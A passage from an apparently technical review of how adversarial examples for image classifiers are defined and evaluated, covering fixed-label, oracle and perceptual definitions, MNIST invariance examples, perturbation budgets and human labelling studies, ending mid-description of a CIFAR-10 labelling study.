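| Majority label | "Cat" up to 5, "dog" from 5 to 5.5 | Fails | Fails |
| Adaptive | "Cat" between 4 and 5 | Passes | Passes |

Under the fixed-label definition, A fails because it answers "dog" between 5.2 and 5.5. At 5.3, for example, 65% of people would agree with that answer. B passes because it switches to "dog" just outside the norm ball, even though it still answers "cat" at 5.5, where 75% of people say "dog".

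Using the oracle reverses both verdicts. At least 70% of people say "cat" up to 4.6, and at least 70% say "dog" from 5.4. Between those points the pictures have no label, so A can switch at 5.2 without making an error. B is wrong from 5.4 to 5.5, and each picture in that range is an invariance example.

If we treat the majority label as the truth, the correct answer changes at 5. A switches 0.2 too late and B 0.6 too late, so both fail. B's failure is more serious, because A is wrong only on pictures where at least 40% of people agree with it, while B is also wrong where only a quarter do.

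The Bayes classifier also switches at 5, which is 0.5 away from the test item. The adaptive definition therefore requires "cat" only between 4 and 5, and both models give that answer there. A model that answered "cat" to every picture on the line would also pass, and the tester would notice its fault only on test items from the dog side.

Both models also pass under the kept-label rule, because they output "cat" wherever "cat" is still the correct label, whether that is up to 4.6 by the oracle or up to 5 by majority. The rule does not count B's errors between 5.4 and 5.5.

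The oracle's verdicts also depend on the agreement threshold. At 55%, "dog" becomes the correct label from 5.1, so A fails too. At 80%, "dog" becomes correct only from 5.6, which is outside the norm ball, so both models pass. But the test item then has no correct label, since only 75% of people call it a cat. Testers should fix the threshold in advance, because someone who picks it after seeing the results could produce any of these outcomes.

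With a real panel, the label also depends on chance. Ten people have a 22% chance of giving the test item fewer than seven "cat" votes, which would leave it without a label, and fifty people still have a 16% chance of falling short of 70%. The majority label is more stable here, since ten people would give "cat" a majority 92% of the time.

The original label matters most under the fixed-label definition. A single annotator would have had a one-in-four chance of labelling the test item "dog". With that label, both models would fail before any attack, and a model could pass only by answering "dog" from 3.5 to 5.5, including the stretch up to 4 where everyone sees a cat. The oracle and majority definitions don't use the original label y, so it wouldn't affect them.

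### When a perfect model fails

Under the fixed-label definition, even a model that always gives the correct answer can fail. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with parity, which is whether certain bits in a string contain an odd or even number of ones. Flipping one of those bits changes the correct answer. A perfect model changes its answer too, which the fixed-label definition counts as an error, so its robust accuracy is zero with a budget of one flip. Under the oracle definition, a perfect model has 100% robust accuracy at any budget.

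Larger budgets make the problem worse. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. The best model under the fixed-label definition then gives every input the same label, while the best model under the oracle definition labels every input correctly. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the attacked input's own label because many of the inputs it studies lie near the boundary between classes.

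Ambiguous labels can cause the same problem at small budgets. Chowdhury and Urner construct a case in which the two labels are almost equally likely for every input. In a simpler version, pictures are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 2, and one annotator labels each. For any picture, 51% of annotators would answer "cat" if it lies above 1 and "dog" if it lies below. The most accurate model switches from "dog" to "cat" at 1 and is wrong on 49% of the pictures. With a budget of 0.05, it also fails on every picture within 0.05 of 1, which raises its failure rate to about 51.6%. A model that answers "cat" to everything fails on only 50%, so the fixed-label score would favour it even though it ignores the picture.

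The choice of definition matters to a long-running argument about whether robustness and accuracy conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, gives a theoretical example in which improving one damages the other. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in this example may change the true label, in which case a model that correctly predicts the new label loses robustness by definition. In their experiments, adding training data while keeping the type of model fixed improved accuracy without reducing robustness. This doesn't rule out other causes of a conflict, but the theoretical example depends heavily on how an adversarial example is defined.

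Under the oracle definition, even a classifier that makes few errors can be easy to attack. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if any classifier is wrong on 1% of random rows of 10,000 bits, an attacker who can change about 117 bits can turn half of all rows into ones the classifier gets wrong. The proof assumes that every row is equally likely, which is not true of photographs, so it doesn't show how far an attacker would have to alter a picture.

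The adaptive definition removes the conflict by design, because the Bayes classifier never fails on a picture that it labels correctly. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently reached a similar definition, but their region contains every point that is closer to x than to any point of the other class. For the test item at 4.5, if pictures occur all along the line, this region is everything below 4.75, so a model has to withstand any change that makes the picture more catlike, but only changes of less than 0.25 towards the dog. Chowdhury and Urner's region is a ball that extends 0.5 both ways. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no classifier as accurate as the Bayes classifier can have a strictly larger region around every point.

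Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so Chowdhury and Urner offer a substitute based on the dataset. They set the radius around each item to a fraction of its distance to the nearest item with a different label. The fraction can be at most half if the regions of different classes are not to overlap. This works poorly on ambiguous data. If one annotator has called the picture at 4.7 a dog, as 35% of people would, the radius around 4.5 shrinks to 0.1. Their guarantee that training on such regions preserves accuracy applies only to a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, and only if each input always receives the same label.

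Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri allow for uncertain labels by using more neighbours. In one of their examples, which is much like the cat-dog line, the probability of one label rises evenly from 0 to 1. They show that the number of neighbours must grow faster than the logarithm of the dataset's size. With fewer neighbours, chance disagreements cause the classifier to give wrong answers inside regions where its output should be constant.

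### Whether people's answers make a label correct

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until everyone who looks at it sees a cat. Its label is "dog" if we go by what was photographed, and "cat" if we go by what people see.

If an image's origin decides its label, no alteration can change that label, so the fixed-label definition is exactly right whatever the attacker's budget. Diochnos and colleagues describe the model's task under this definition as finding the true label of an original when it receives only a corrupted version. A perfect score may still be impossible. On the cat-dog line, an attacker with a budget of 1 can turn both a photographed cat at 4.5 and a photographed dog at 5.5 into the same picture at 5. The model has to give that picture one answer, so it must get at least one of the originals wrong.

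If appearance determines the correct label, the altered dog should be labeled "cat", and a model that answers "dog" is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues take this view when they equate the oracle for digits with what people say they see. Petersen and Zech likewise interpret their ground truth as how a human would classify the input.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define adversarial examples by the mistakes they cause, not by how they look. They argue that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgement, because if human answers defined the truth, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where mathematics determines the right answer and hurried people often get it wrong.

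Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weaker for altered pictures. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and they call it philosophically difficult to say what its real class is. In their experiment on brief viewing, they used the label that people had given the clean picture, on the grounds that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class in the altered one. They add that fooling people with unlimited time will require a better source of truth than people's visual labels.

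They also show a picture where this justification fails. The ImageNet cat in it already looked somewhat like a dog, and after a change of 8 steps per colour value, the same size as the usual CIFAR-10 budget, it looks like a dog even on long inspection. They left this picture out of the experiment.

Elsayed and colleagues' argument about human error covers fewer cases than it first appears to. If a careful panel's answers define the label, the panel as a whole can't be wrong, but a single viewer or a hurried group still can. Their own experiment works this way, using unhurried viewing as the standard for judging brief viewing. We have to choose between labeling a picture by its origin and labeling it by its appearance only when it misleads every careful viewer.

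Dataset makers have not settled whether a label should describe what was photographed or what people see in the picture, either. ImageNet reviewers identified a city from its bridge to confirm that a yellow car was a taxi, treating the label as a fact about the car and what they saw as evidence for it. CIFAR-10H records people's answers, regardless of which animal was photographed. The right choice can depend on how the model will be used. For example, a model for a wildlife survey should identify the animal that was there, while a filter that keeps disturbing pictures away from viewers should respond to what those viewers will see.

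### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) defines adversarial examples without relying on a correct label. Two inputs are Doppelgängers if a person, in a given situation, cannot tell them apart. The pair is adversarial if the model gives them different labels. In one example, most people can't distinguish two pictures of a cat, but the model MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian".

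An adversarial example can be defined as a change in the model's prediction between two inputs that people can't tell apart. This definition uses the limits of human perception, rather than a norm ball, to decide which inputs are neighbours, so two pictures that look the same are neighbours however many pixel values differ between them. A model passes this test even if it gives both pictures the same wrong label, so the test measures only consistency.

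Kamberov calls a classifier perceptually regular if it always gives the same label to inputs that people can't tell apart. For some sets of categories, no such classifier exists, because people may be able to tell A from C even when they can't tell A from B or B from C. Suppose people can't distinguish two brightness levels that differ by less than 2%. They can easily distinguish 100 from 200, but it's possible to get from 100 to 200 in 36 steps that are each too small to notice. However it is trained, a model that labels 100 "dim" and 200 "bright" has to change its label at some step, and it then gives different labels to two levels that look the same.

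This problem can be avoided if there are gaps between the possible levels. If the only possible levels are 50 to 60 and 100 to 120, no chain of unnoticeable steps connects the two groups, so a model can label one "dim" and the other "bright" without separating any lookalikes. With three labels, it would have to split a group and separate some lookalikes. Kamberov proves that a perceptually regular classifier can use at most as many labels as there are unconnected groups, and calls a classification problem well defined if it has no more labels than that.

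If people can't notice very small steps along the cat-dog line, the whole line is a single group. A and B then each have adversarial Doppelgängers on either side of the point where the model switches labels, as would any model that uses both labels. Under the oracle definition, however, a model that switches anywhere between 4.6 and 5.4 makes no error on any test item at any budget, because the pictures around its switch have no correct label.

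That advantage depends on not judging the model's answers where there is no label. If the model had to answer "can't tell" exactly where the panel can't agree, its answer would have to change at both 4.6 and 5.4, and there would be lookalikes on either side of each point. Kamberov warns of a related problem with training data. If the data cover only part of a connected group and developers teach the model to answer "not available" for the rest, some training pictures will have lookalikes with a different label.

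When a problem is well defined, robustness and accuracy can coincide. Suppose that each of two classes makes up half of all inputs, and that every input and its lookalikes together make up at least 1%. If a model labels more than 98% of each class correctly, its errors in either class make up less than 1% of all inputs. That is too few to include an input and all its lookalikes, so every misclassified input has a lookalike that the model labels correctly. Every error is then an adversarial Doppelgänger, and the model can become more robust only by making fewer errors. A photograph and its lookalikes are a minute share of all possible inputs, so the required accuracy for photographs would be very close to 100%.

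### Matching the definition to the purpose

| Definition | What the tester has to know | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | The original's label | Leaderboards and automated attacks with small budgets; systems that must recover what the camera recorded |
| Oracle | People's answers to attacked inputs, and an agreement threshold | Comparisons with human perception; filters that should respond to what viewers see |
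| Majority label | The label distributions of attacked inputs, from panels large enough to settle close votes | Systems that must always choose a label and whose owners accept majority rule |
| Adaptive | Where the best possible classifier changes its answer, or an estimate from the data | Designing training methods, especially where some classes lie much closer together than others |
| Kamberov's perceptual definition | Which inputs people can't tell apart | Checking that a model treats lookalikes consistently |

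The adaptive definition is a poor fit for security, since a real attacker won't stop where the Bayes classifier changes its answer. The fixed-label definition remains the most practical for large tests. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, checking it at one test point requires only the model and that point's correct label. The oracle definition requires correct labels throughout the norm ball. A panel can confirm a failure by looking at one attacked picture, but it can't confirm a pass without looking at every picture in the ball.

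A tester can combine the two by running an ordinary fixed-label attack and showing a panel the pictures that fooled the model. If the panel no longer gives a picture its original label, the tester drops that failure. On the cat-dog line, the tester would drop model A's failure if the attack had returned the picture at 5.3. The attack would then have to continue, or the score might be too high, because another picture within the budget might fool the model and still look like a cat.

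This procedure would never catch model B, whose answer doesn't change anywhere in the norm ball. To find its errors, someone has to search for alterations that change what people see and then check whether the model's answer changes too. Tramèr and colleagues automated part of this search, but found that the search worked better with a person involved.

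## Deciding how large a change may be before the label changes

The fixed-label definition assigns the original label to every picture in the norm ball, so the budget has to be small enough that people would give them that label too. But a budget that small may also exclude harmless changes, such as blur, that shouldn't fool a model. With the usual distance measures, one budget can be too small for some changes and too large for others.

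### Equal distances, different pictures

An MNIST digit is a list of 784 brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), most of them near 0 or 1. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that turns into a 5 when only 20 pixels change, so the ℓ2 distance between the two images is at most √20, or about 4.5. Fading the original 3 by raising black pixels to 0.2 and lowering white ones to 0.8 leaves it easy to read, but changes every value by about 0.2, for an ℓ2 distance of about 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. An ℓ2 budget of 5 therefore includes the image of the digit 5 but excludes the faded 3, and any budget large enough to include the faded 3 also includes the digit 5.

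The ℓ∞ distance works better for this pair, because fading changes each pixel by only 0.2, but it fails on other pairs. Adding a single white speck to a black corner gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and leaves the digit readable, while Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into different digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4.

In photographs, too, replacing the object can take a change no larger than noise that people can't see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. If a model's label has to stay the same under every change of that size, the model has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry, a change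 of 23.2, while a nearly invisible perturbation measured 24.3. They add that their picture shows two objects, so its label was ambiguous even before the change. Replacing a smaller object takes a smaller change. A change of half the brightness range across a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has an ℓ2 size of only 8.7.

Muthukumar and colleagues show that a large change to an image can be harmless. A photograph of a rose hip still looked like a rose hip after they added noise, motion blur or extra colour saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, but another change of the same size turned it into something else.

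Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that gives a picture x a new label:

ε*(x) = the smallest size of δ for which O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥

If 70% agreement is required, the test item at 4.5 on the cat-dog line becomes a dog at 5.4, so its ε* is 0.9. The budget of 1 was larger than that, so model B could pass while labeling a dog as a cat. If 55% agreement is enough, ε* falls to 0.6.

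Now suppose that some harmless change is larger than ε*(x). If the budget is below ε*(x), the test leaves this change out, so a model can pass even if the change fools it. If the budget is large enough to include the change, the norm ball also contains a picture with a new label, and a model can pass only by misclassifying that picture.

### Why a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

A better distance might avoid this dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any picture x, every picture with the same label is closer to x than every picture with a different label. They call a failure of this condition distance-oracle misalignment. The condition is so strict that ordinary distance fails it even on the cat-dog line. The test item at 4.5 is 3.5 away from an obvious cat at 1, but only 1.5 away from an obvious dog at 6.

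Building an aligned distance is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose we have an aligned distance for handwritten digits. We can store one example of each digit and give any new digit the label of its nearest stored example. If the new digit is a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine examples, so this method classifies every digit correctly.

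The proof also works in the other direction, because a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance between two pictures is 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. But this distance treats all 3s as identical, so a budget of 0.5 would let the attacker replace one 3 with any other.

The lemma rules out a perfect distance that is easier to build than the classifier under test, but not useful approximations. A tester also doesn't need alignment, because the norm ball only has to contain the changes of interest and exclude those that alter the label. It can leave out other pictures with the same label.

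### How often people changed their labels

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples from MNIST digits to find out whether the perturbation budgets in use were too large. They chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which models withstood large perturbations.

Their program starts with a test digit, such as an 8, and collects training digits with other labels. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants and resizes them, then picks the version closest to the 8. For the ℓ∞ attack, it blends the 8 towards this target as far as the budget allows. It also uses only convincing targets, so a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4.

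A second version of the program limits the number of changed pixels, known as the ℓ0 distance. It groups the pixels that differ substantially between the two digits, tries different combinations of groups, and uses an image-generating network to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. This halves the number of changed pixels on average. In the successful examples, about 26 of the 784 pixels changed.

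One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that kept each change within the allowed size. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the digit the same new label.

| Change allowed | Made by | People changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | Program | 55% |
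| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling does not explain the changes in the table. The last two rows also show that a program can badly underestimate how many digits could change label within a given budget.

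Some of the percentages probably rest on a looser rule than 70% agreement. An earlier version of the study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, gives the same 21% for the 0.3 budget in its table. But at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 digits. They agreed on the old label for 74 and reached no agreement on the other 12. The 21% probably includes every digit whose most popular label changed, which is how both papers selected digits for testing models. For the ℓ0 attack, the strict count is 48 instead of 55.

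Whether a digit meets the 70% rule also depends on how many people vote on it. Forty people labelling 50 altered digits each produce 2,000 votes. If these covered all the altered digits in the table, each digit received about five. With five voters, the rule requires four to agree, and a digit that 60% of all viewers would relabel has only a 34% chance of getting those four votes.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

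In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST model certified as robust on 87% of test digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran the model on their 100 program-generated examples at this budget. It gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

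The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%, but 63% fits the other results. People changed their label on 37 of the 100 digits, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them on the other 63. The same arithmetic gives 12% for the handmade digits. Any model whose answer stayed constant within the budget would have received these scores, however it was trained.

The certificate proves that f(x′) = y for every x′ in the norm ball, but no calculation on the model alone can prove that y is the right label for x′. If the ball contains a digit that people would label differently, the certificate guarantees that the model gets that digit wrong.

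If the handmade examples are typical, 88% of digits can be altered within the budget in a way that changes their label. The certificate covers 87% of digits. At least 75% of digits must therefore belong to both groups (88 + 87 − 100 = 75), and the model provably fails on all of these under the oracle definition. Its robust accuracy under that definition is at most 25%. If the certificate covered every digit, robust accuracy would be at most 12%.

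Jacobsen and colleagues show how such stability is possible with a simple model that first rounds every pixel to black or white. A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white pixel only to 0.6, so rounding restores the original digit. People see the grey picture, with new strokes at 0.4 next to old ones that have faded to 0.6. The model therefore still outputs the digit somebody originally wrote, even though viewers now see a different one.

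Testing on ordinary MNIST digits doesn't reveal the problem, because they are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so few resemble the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that counting the bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and that this clue still works after changes of 0.4. A model can score well by using such clues, although they have little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

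Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated the gap in testing with an artificial task, in which a model classifies points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the model ignores 10 of the coordinates when it measures a point's distance from the centre. It is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary points, but an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the model's output, by altering only the ignored coordinates. Standard attacks find no errors that start from the inner sphere, so a tester who relied on them would call those points robust.

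Adversarial training seems to make models ignore more of the changes that people notice, though the size of the effect is uncertain. On the 21 digits whose label changed at a budget of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended network agreed with people on seven (33%), while a network trained against 0.3 perturbations agreed on none. In the earlier version, however, the undefended network also agreed on none. Better evidence comes from a series of networks trained with increasing budgets, which agreed with people on the altered digits less often as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

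*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with another network. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under standard attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on handmade invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79.0% under standard attacks and 71.0% on the invariance examples. For this training, the researchers had ten people relabel 500 generated digits, because they found the program's own labels unreliable. When they trained an ordinary network further on examples with the program's labels, its clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

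### Whether the usual budgets for photographs are safer

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large. They equal about 77 and 102 steps on a 255-step scale, roughly ten to thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. An attacker who can change each colour value by only 4 or 8 steps can't simply draw a new object, so the MNIST results don't show that those smaller budgets are too large.

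The margin is narrower than that comparison suggests. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked pictures look unchanged to them and others look partly like another category, and at 32/255 the label often changes. They base these limits on looking at examples, not on a panel's answers. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they treat changes as imperceptible only up to 4/255, so 8/255 isn't safe for every dataset. Tramèr and colleagues cite Kenneth Co and colleagues, who made a cat look like a shower curtain with a change of 16/255, and Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with 25/255.

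Some studies have measured whether people notice the change at all. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers an ImageNet photograph and its attacked version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then asked whether the two pictures were the same. The workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, compared with 7% of pairs with a change of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

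In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs side by side and tried to pick the altered one. They did no better than chance when the size of the change was 4/255 but were right 60.8% of the time when it was 8/255.

If people can't tell two pictures apart, they have no reason to label them differently. This is good support for a budget of 4/255 on clear photographs, where changes that small are hard to see. At 8/255, many people notice a change, but they can notice a faint pattern on a cat and still recognize the cat. Only a panel that labels the attacked pictures can show how often the label changes.

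Neither budget solves the problem of ambiguous originals. On the cat-dog line, a picture at 4.95 loses its "cat" majority after a change of only 0.05, and a change of 8 steps was enough to make Elsayed and colleagues' doglike cat look like a dog.

Small budgets also leave out harmless changes that easily fool models. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. On 100 ImageNet categories, its accuracy was 55.7% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, but only 4.6% under an attack that slightly bends the picture. People noticed the bending in 17% of image pairs, not much more than the 11% for the ℓ∞ attack. When the attacker could choose among five kinds of change, accuracy was 0.5%.

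Researchers know less about the opposite error on photographs, where a model keeps its answer despite a large change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies this error and notes that researchers can measure how people's recognition changes as a picture is altered, but haven't done so for such changes.

### Other ways to limit the attacker

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single large norm ball. Each depends on a different assumption about how people see.

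| Limit | Assumption about human vision |
|---|---|
| A smaller budget for all pictures | Below some size, no change alters anyone's label |
| A budget for each picture | Pictures differ in how much change they tolerate, and something measurable, such as contrast, predicts how much |
| A perceptual distance | A network's internal responses show how different two pictures look to people, and pictures that look alike have the same label |
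| Limits that depend on direction | Labels change when a picture moves towards known pictures from other categories |

Addepalli and colleagues observed that labels change at smaller budgets for low-contrast pictures than for high-contrast ones, which makes sense because a faint outline is easier to cover. Jacobsen and colleagues also doubted that one radius suits a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. *VIP* (2025) reports that perturbations are most visible in uniform regions, which suggests that the budget should also vary within a picture, for example between a clear sky and a patch of grass. A separate radius for each picture would still allow equally large changes in every direction, so it couldn't include the faded 3 while excluding the 5.

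Addepalli and colleagues also tried changing the attack instead of the budget. Gradient-based attacks on a robust network tend to add features of another category, while attacks based on random search tend to leave the label intact. They therefore scored models at 16/255 mainly with two search attacks. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 35.31% accuracy, compared with 26.57% under AutoAttack. The higher score may be fairer, but the search attacks may also have missed valid adversarial examples. To find out, a tester would have to look at the images on which only AutoAttack succeeded.

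Ignoring label changes hurts training at 16/255. In one example, a frog looks partly like a deer after the attack but keeps the training label "frog". With standard adversarial training, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

**Perceptual distances.** The best-known one is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It feeds both pictures into a neural network and compares the network's internal responses at several stages. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, φ(x) is the list of these responses after rescaling, and the distance is:

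d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

LPIPS can distinguish perturbations that have the same ℓ∞ size. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks with the same 8/255 budget. One changed 99.3% of the pixels and the other 61.3%, so the first had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the second. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 that resulted from cropping two pixels and resizing the picture.

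Laidlaw and colleagues assume that people can't tell two pictures apart when the true perceptual distance between them is below some threshold, and that LPIPS approximates this distance. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94). But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for individual pictures. With the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed one attack in 9% of pairs and another in 27%, perhaps because the second attack's changes came closer to the limit.

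People can also notice a change that leaves the label the same. They noticed a strong recolouring attack in 75% of pairs, but recolouring a chair doesn't change its label. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual LPIPS network couldn't distinguish perturbations that change the label from those that don't, but an adversarially trained network could. That network had learned the categories, as we would expect from the lemma. Muthukumar and colleagues add that attackers can fool perceptual distances too, because these are also neural networks.

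**Limits that depend on direction.** Muthukumar and colleagues call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the label. They estimate these directions from the training data, with 50 representative pictures from each category. For a picture x, each stored picture z with a different label gives one unsafe direction. The threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value, over all such z, of:

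(how far δ moves x in the direction of z) / (½ × the distance from x to z)

Movement away from z counts as zero. Suppose a stored image of a cat is at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from a photograph of a dog. A change of 4 directly towards the cat image has a threat of 0.8, and a change of 6 in the same direction has a threat of 1.2. A change of 40 at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of 0. If the limit is 1, the attacker may make the changes of 4 and 40 but not the change of 6.

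Muthukumar and colleagues prove that if we knew exactly where every label changes, a perfect classifier would never fail within a limit of 1. In practice, the factor of ½ is a guess that the label changes about halfway to z. They tested the method on ImageNet with 30 kinds of harmless corruption at five levels of severity. For label-changing perturbations, they replaced one photograph with another from a different category. Their measure separated these replacements from most of the corruptions, which ℓ∞ couldn't do. It performed about as well as DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained on human judgements of similarity.

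However, swapping whole photographs is an easy test. A change of only 19 turned the goldfinch into a pineapple. By the formula, that change can't reach a threat of 1 unless some stored picture is within 38 of the original. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 38 corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 steps per colour value. Unrelated photographs usually differ by much more, so the method would probably allow the change from goldfinch to pineapple.

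Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored RobustBench models on ImageNet at 16/255, after pulling AutoAttack's perturbations back within the new limit. The best model's score rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Part of the increase may come from a weaker attack, because AutoAttack hadn't searched for the best perturbations within that limit.

### Choosing and justifying a budget

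No formula gives the right budget for a new dataset, but a tester can estimate how often a proposed budget allows the label to change.

1. Decide which changes matter for the test's purpose, and choose a distance that suits them. An ℓ∞ ball is reasonable for faint changes across a whole picture, but not for blur or for replacing small objects.

2. Take a random sample of test items and try to change what each one shows within several candidate budgets, such as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Use both a program and a person with an image editor. The smallest successful change gives an upper limit on ε*(x), since a smaller one may exist. This search shouldn't depend on the model under test.

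3. Show the results to a panel, mixed with unaltered pictures. Fix the number of votes and the agreement rule in advance, and count pictures without agreement separately from those with a new label.

4. Choose a budget at which label changes are rare compared with the differences the test has to detect. If none of 100 sampled pictures changes its label, the true rate could still be about 3%. The top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench differ by only 0.6 percentage points. To show that label changes affect fewer pictures than that, a tester would need about 500 pictures without a single change, and even then the editors might have missed some.

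5. Report robust accuracy at several budgets, with the rate of label changes at each one. If the budget varies between pictures, publish the rule that sets it. Describe a certificate as proof that the answer stays constant, and give the rate of label changes next to it.

6. Test large harmless changes separately instead of enlarging the norm ball to include them. A noticing study like the one by Laidlaw and colleagues can help set comparable limits. In theirs, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 were about equally visible, at 11% and 12% of pairs.

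## Checking attacked images with human viewers

Even a cautious budget can let an attack change a picture's correct label, so testers also need to show people the attacked pictures. They can ask viewers whether someone has altered a picture or what it shows, but the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Viewers notice when an attacker tints a horse green, but they still call it a horse. If the attacker reshapes the horse until it looks like a dog, viewers may think they are seeing an ordinary photograph of a dog.

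### Noticing a change and changing the label

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot altered photographs of birds. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person saw ten photographs, each in its original form and in four attacked versions with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of those of 8/255.

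Laidlaw and colleagues' workers noticed only 39% of the ImageNet changes of 8/255, but they saw each picture for one second. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants examples of altered pictures, and then several versions of each bird. Detection rates also depend on how readily people answer "altered". An attack had changed four out of five of the bird pictures, so someone who always answered "altered" would have caught every attack. The detection rates therefore mean little without the rate at which people called unaltered pictures "altered", which Redgrave and Czajka plot next to them.

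The study concludes that attacks with changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. That is a fair point if a human operator is watching the system. But the study didn't ask anyone which bird a picture showed, so it can't show whether the attacks changed the label a person would give.

Studies that do ask for a label find that people can still label images correctly after quite large changes. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people from Prolific labelled 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that an image generator had altered to fool a classifier. The average ℓ2 change was 0.68, above the usual budget of 0.5. The classifier labelled 2% of the pictures correctly, while the most popular human answer was correct for 94%. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs from ten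 ImageNet categories after an attack had overlaid them with a geometric mask. They were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level.

### The pictures that fooled the best CIFAR-10 model

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of label changes at 8/255. The team trained the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. Under AutoAttack, it mislabels 2,629 of the 10,000 images, including the 632 that it mislabels without any attack.

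Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 pictures, choosing one of the ten categories for each and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, also labelled them in the same format. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labels matched the original, or if one person gave the original label with high confidence.

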